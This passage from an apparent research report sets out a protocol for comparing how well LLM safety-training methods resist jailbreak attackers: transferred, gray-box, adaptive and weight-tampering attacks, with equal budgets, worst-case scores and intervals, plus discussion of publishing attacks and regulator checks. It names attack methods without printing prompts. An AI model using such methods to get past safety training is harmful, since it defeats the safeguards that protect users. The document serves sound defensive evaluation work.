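which gives *q* ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy is worth 0.34 percentage points here. Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, disclosure cost the company something in 11. When the attacker could pick the best of the nine attacks, disclosure cost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but their numbers support only the narrower claim that the company is worse off if it reveals which classifier it picked. Publishing *q* would not hurt it, because at that value both practice models work equally well for the attacker. The random choice must stay secret, like the key in a cipher, so the result fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than it first appears to.

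The two cases suggest that attackers' knowledge of how a defence works matters much more than their knowledge that it exists, although one case concerns agents and the other pictures. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues, consistent with both cases, that secrecy is risky as the main protection but acceptable as one measure among many, and that openness does not require a developer to disclose every detail. Rando and colleagues add that secrecy keeps researchers from examining a system properly, so an apparent gain in safety may leave real weaknesses undiscovered.

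Rankings of safety training methods should therefore assume an attacker who knows how each method works. A developer that relies on secrecy can also report a result for an attacker without this knowledge. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much protection the developer would lose if the secret came out.

### What a saturated test is good for

The positions also differ on how to treat tests that every method fails. When the IHO researchers counted any answer with a harm score above 0.5 as a success, IHO succeeded on every request against all three trained models. The table above uses a stricter threshold of 0.8. The result at 0.5 is a strong reason not to rely on any of the three methods alone, but it can't be used to rank them.

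Rando and colleagues want researchers to say whether they are studying real-world security or trying to advance scientific understanding, and they favour narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work. A decision about whether to release a model needs the strongest attack available, even if that attack succeeds almost every time against every method. To compare methods, researchers need an attacker with a stated limit, so that some difference remains to be measured. One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester records results as the attacker's budget grows.

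### A protocol for comparing two methods

The protocol below is this report's own synthesis of the evidence. Each step guards against an error that appears in at least one published comparison or would be easy to make.

1. **State the attacker before testing.** Write down what the attacker knows, can reach and may spend. Otherwise a tester can choose the budget after seeing where the two curves cross, and readers may take two different "gray-box" attackers for the same one.

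2. **Use the same base model, training data and utility floor.** This stops a method from getting credit for a better starting model, as could happen with the Llama 2 model in the IHO study. The utility floor is a minimum level of ability together with a maximum rate of needless refusals. It excludes methods that resist attacks by damaging the model or by making it refuse nearly everything.

3. **Run transferred, gray-box and adaptive attacks at equal budgets.** If the informed attacker also gets more tries, nobody can tell whether knowledge or persistence changed the order. The budget should include any queries used to train an attacking model. Plain requests belong in the test as well. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Luo and Han found that old prompts asking the model to play an unrestricted character did worse than simply asking. If the developer will publish the weights, the test also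 needs white-box and tampering attacks.

4. **Try equally hard to break each method.** Equal queries are not equal effort. The second template that broke R2D2 came from people who had thought about how its developers trained it, and a method that nobody has studied in this way will look better than it is. The same testers should spend the same number of hours on each method, with full details of both, and half of them should start with the other method so that practice doesn't favour one. Nasr and colleagues likewise recommend giving human testers the details of any defence.

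5. **Try every attack found on every method.** The most damaging attack on one model may come from work on another, as in the refusal-direction experiment on Llama 2.

6. **Apply the consistency check.** It catches a weak search by an attacker with more access. If a result fails, the tester should replace it with the higher success rate and keep looking for a better attack.

7. **Report worst-case scores with intervals.** Averages hide the attack that a real attacker would choose. The highest of many noisy success rates also tends to be too high by chance, so the tester should select attacks on one set of requests and score them on another. People should check a sample of answers from each method, since a judge may err more on one than on the other. The judge must not be part of either defence. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence which uses the judge to screen its own answers would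 get a perfect score by construction.

8. **Use testers independent of the methods' developers.** Even developers who attack their own defence in earnest can overrate it, as JBShield's did. Developers should still try to break their own method first, because they often know best where it is weak.

9. **Retest after release.** New attacks can overturn an old ranking, and companies often change closed models without announcing it. Rando and colleagues note that such changes make results almost impossible to reproduce. Testers need a frozen copy of the version they tested, to separate better attacks from a changed model, and they need the current version to find out whether the claim still holds.

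Skipping some of these steps is sometimes reasonable. A small research group may not be able to hire outside testers, for example, but it should then make a narrower claim. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer go beyond what the success rates support. Often the result is useful and the problem is how the researcher worded it.

### When to write "more robust"

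Suppose a tester has followed the protocol and calculated a 95% interval for the difference between methods A and B under each attacker. The tester should also have chosen a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, below which a difference has little practical importance.

Researchers can claim without qualification that "A is more robust than B" if A's lead against the adaptive attacker is statistically significant and the interval for every other attacker rules out a lead for B larger than the margin. If the weights will be public, A's lead against tampering must also be statistically significant. The claim still applies only to the base models and kinds of request tested.

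The claim "method A is more robust than method B against attacker X" is justified if A outperforms B against X by more than chance would explain, but the results against other attackers are missing, unclear or in B's favour. The claim has to describe X's knowledge, access and budget. If the tester knows that the order reverses under another attacker, they should say so in the same passage.

A comparison doesn't justify ranking one method above the other if the interval for the difference between them includes zero, the attack succeeds almost every time against both, the result fails the consistency check, or either method falls below the utility floor. The same applies if the methods were tested with different requests, judges or budgets. When the interval includes zero, the right wording is "We found no reliable difference." This doesn't mean that the methods are equally robust, because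 the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

Here is an invented example with 400 new requests per attacker. Both methods start from the same base model and meet the utility floor. The scores are worst-case attack success rates, and the intervals treat the two rates as independent.

| Attacker | Method A | Method B | A minus B, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred prompts, 10 queries | 4% | 11% | −7 (−10.6 to −3.4) |
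| Gray-box: output probabilities, 200 queries | 22% | 25% | −3 (−8.9 to +2.9) |
| Adaptive: knows the training method, 200 queries | 61% | 38% | +23 (+16.3 to +29.7) |
| Tampering: fine-tunes the weights | 97% | 96% | +1 (−1.5 to +3.5) |

A is more robust against attackers who transfer prompts and have 10 queries, while B is more robust against attackers who know the training method and have 200 queries. The other two rows, gray-box and tampering, don't establish which method is more robust because both intervals include zero. The tampering results are also saturated.

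The results don't support the unqualified claim for either method. B is clearly ahead against the adaptive attacker, but A could be ahead by as much as 10.6 points against transferred prompts, which exceeds the margin of 5. A developer of method A could truthfully write that the method cuts successful transferred attacks from 11% to 4%, but that sentence would be misleading without the third row.

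Now suppose the testers had skipped the fifth step, and a text written to break A also works on many of the requests B had resisted. B's score against the adaptive attacker rises from 38% to 52%, and its lead over A shrinks from 23 points to 9, with an interval from 2.2 to 15.8.

The table can guide a decision even when neither method is best overall. A company that serves the model through a public interface would probably do better with B, since someone who finds a successful adaptive attack can post it online for anyone to copy. For a developer that plans to publish the weights, the table gives no reason to prefer either method.

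### Cost

In the example, one gray-box attack on two methods takes up to 200 model answers per request for each method, or 400 × 200 × 2 = 160,000 in total. Replaying the best attack text for each request on the other method takes only 800 more. Most of the work is in running new searches and in skilled human testing. At thirty minutes per request, a person would need 200 hours to test all 400 requests on one method, so human testers would usually work on a smaller sample.

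The number of combinations grows quickly with more methods. Pairing all of Luo and Han's attacks and defences would give 285 combinations, even before combining any defences. A tester can save money by running replayed and transferred attacks on every method first, then using experts only on the methods that still look good. This safely eliminates weak methods, since a method that loses to a copied prompt won't do better against someone who can use the same prompt and more. Naming a winner at that stage would be unsafe.

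Reporting uncertainty estimates or statistical tests takes very little work, but Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used either to compare results. Publishing the outcome for each request is also easy, and it lets others run paired tests.

### The risk of publishing attacks

A protocol that requires strong attacks will produce some that work on real products. Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping such research secret would be more dangerous than publishing it, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. The IHO researchers plan to release their program and trained attacking models, but not a collection of successful prompts, since anyone could use those without skill or computing power.

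That distinction helps only partly, because anyone who can run a trained attacking model can use it to produce new prompts. A more cautious approach is to publish the success rates, the outcome for each request and a general description of the attack, and give the exact texts only to the affected developers and other testers. Luo and Han withheld the harmful answers and reported their findings to the companies concerned.

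The case for delaying publication is strongest for closed models, which a company can repair before the details come out. Once people have downloaded an open model, the developer can't repair their copies, so a published attack will keep working on them. After developers have been given the attacks, the next test needs new ones, because a model may have learned to refuse those particular texts.

### What a regulator could verify

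Current laws don't define a standard attacker, but a regulator could check much of this protocol from documents. It could confirm that the developer described the attacker before testing, recalculate the intervals from the outcomes for each request, and compare the budgets in the query logs. It could also see whether the public claim follows from the table.

Testing is harder without special access. Luo and Han note that a company may apply stricter filters to accounts it has flagged for repeated violations. OpenAI suspended the IHO researchers' account during their early experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing. A regulator using an ordinary account might therefore lose access, or might test a more heavily protected system than most users get. To compare training methods, the regulator would need an account exempt from suspension and stricter filtering,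 a frozen version of each model, and the ability to switch off filters outside the model.

Equal effort is the hardest requirement to verify. Logs can record how many hours testers spent on each method, but not how hard they thought. A regulator could instead hire a small team to attack both methods for a fixed time. If that team, with the same access and a tenth of the original budget, clearly beats the reported worst-case score on the same requests, the original test was too weak. Failing to beat the score would prove much less, because another team might still succeed.
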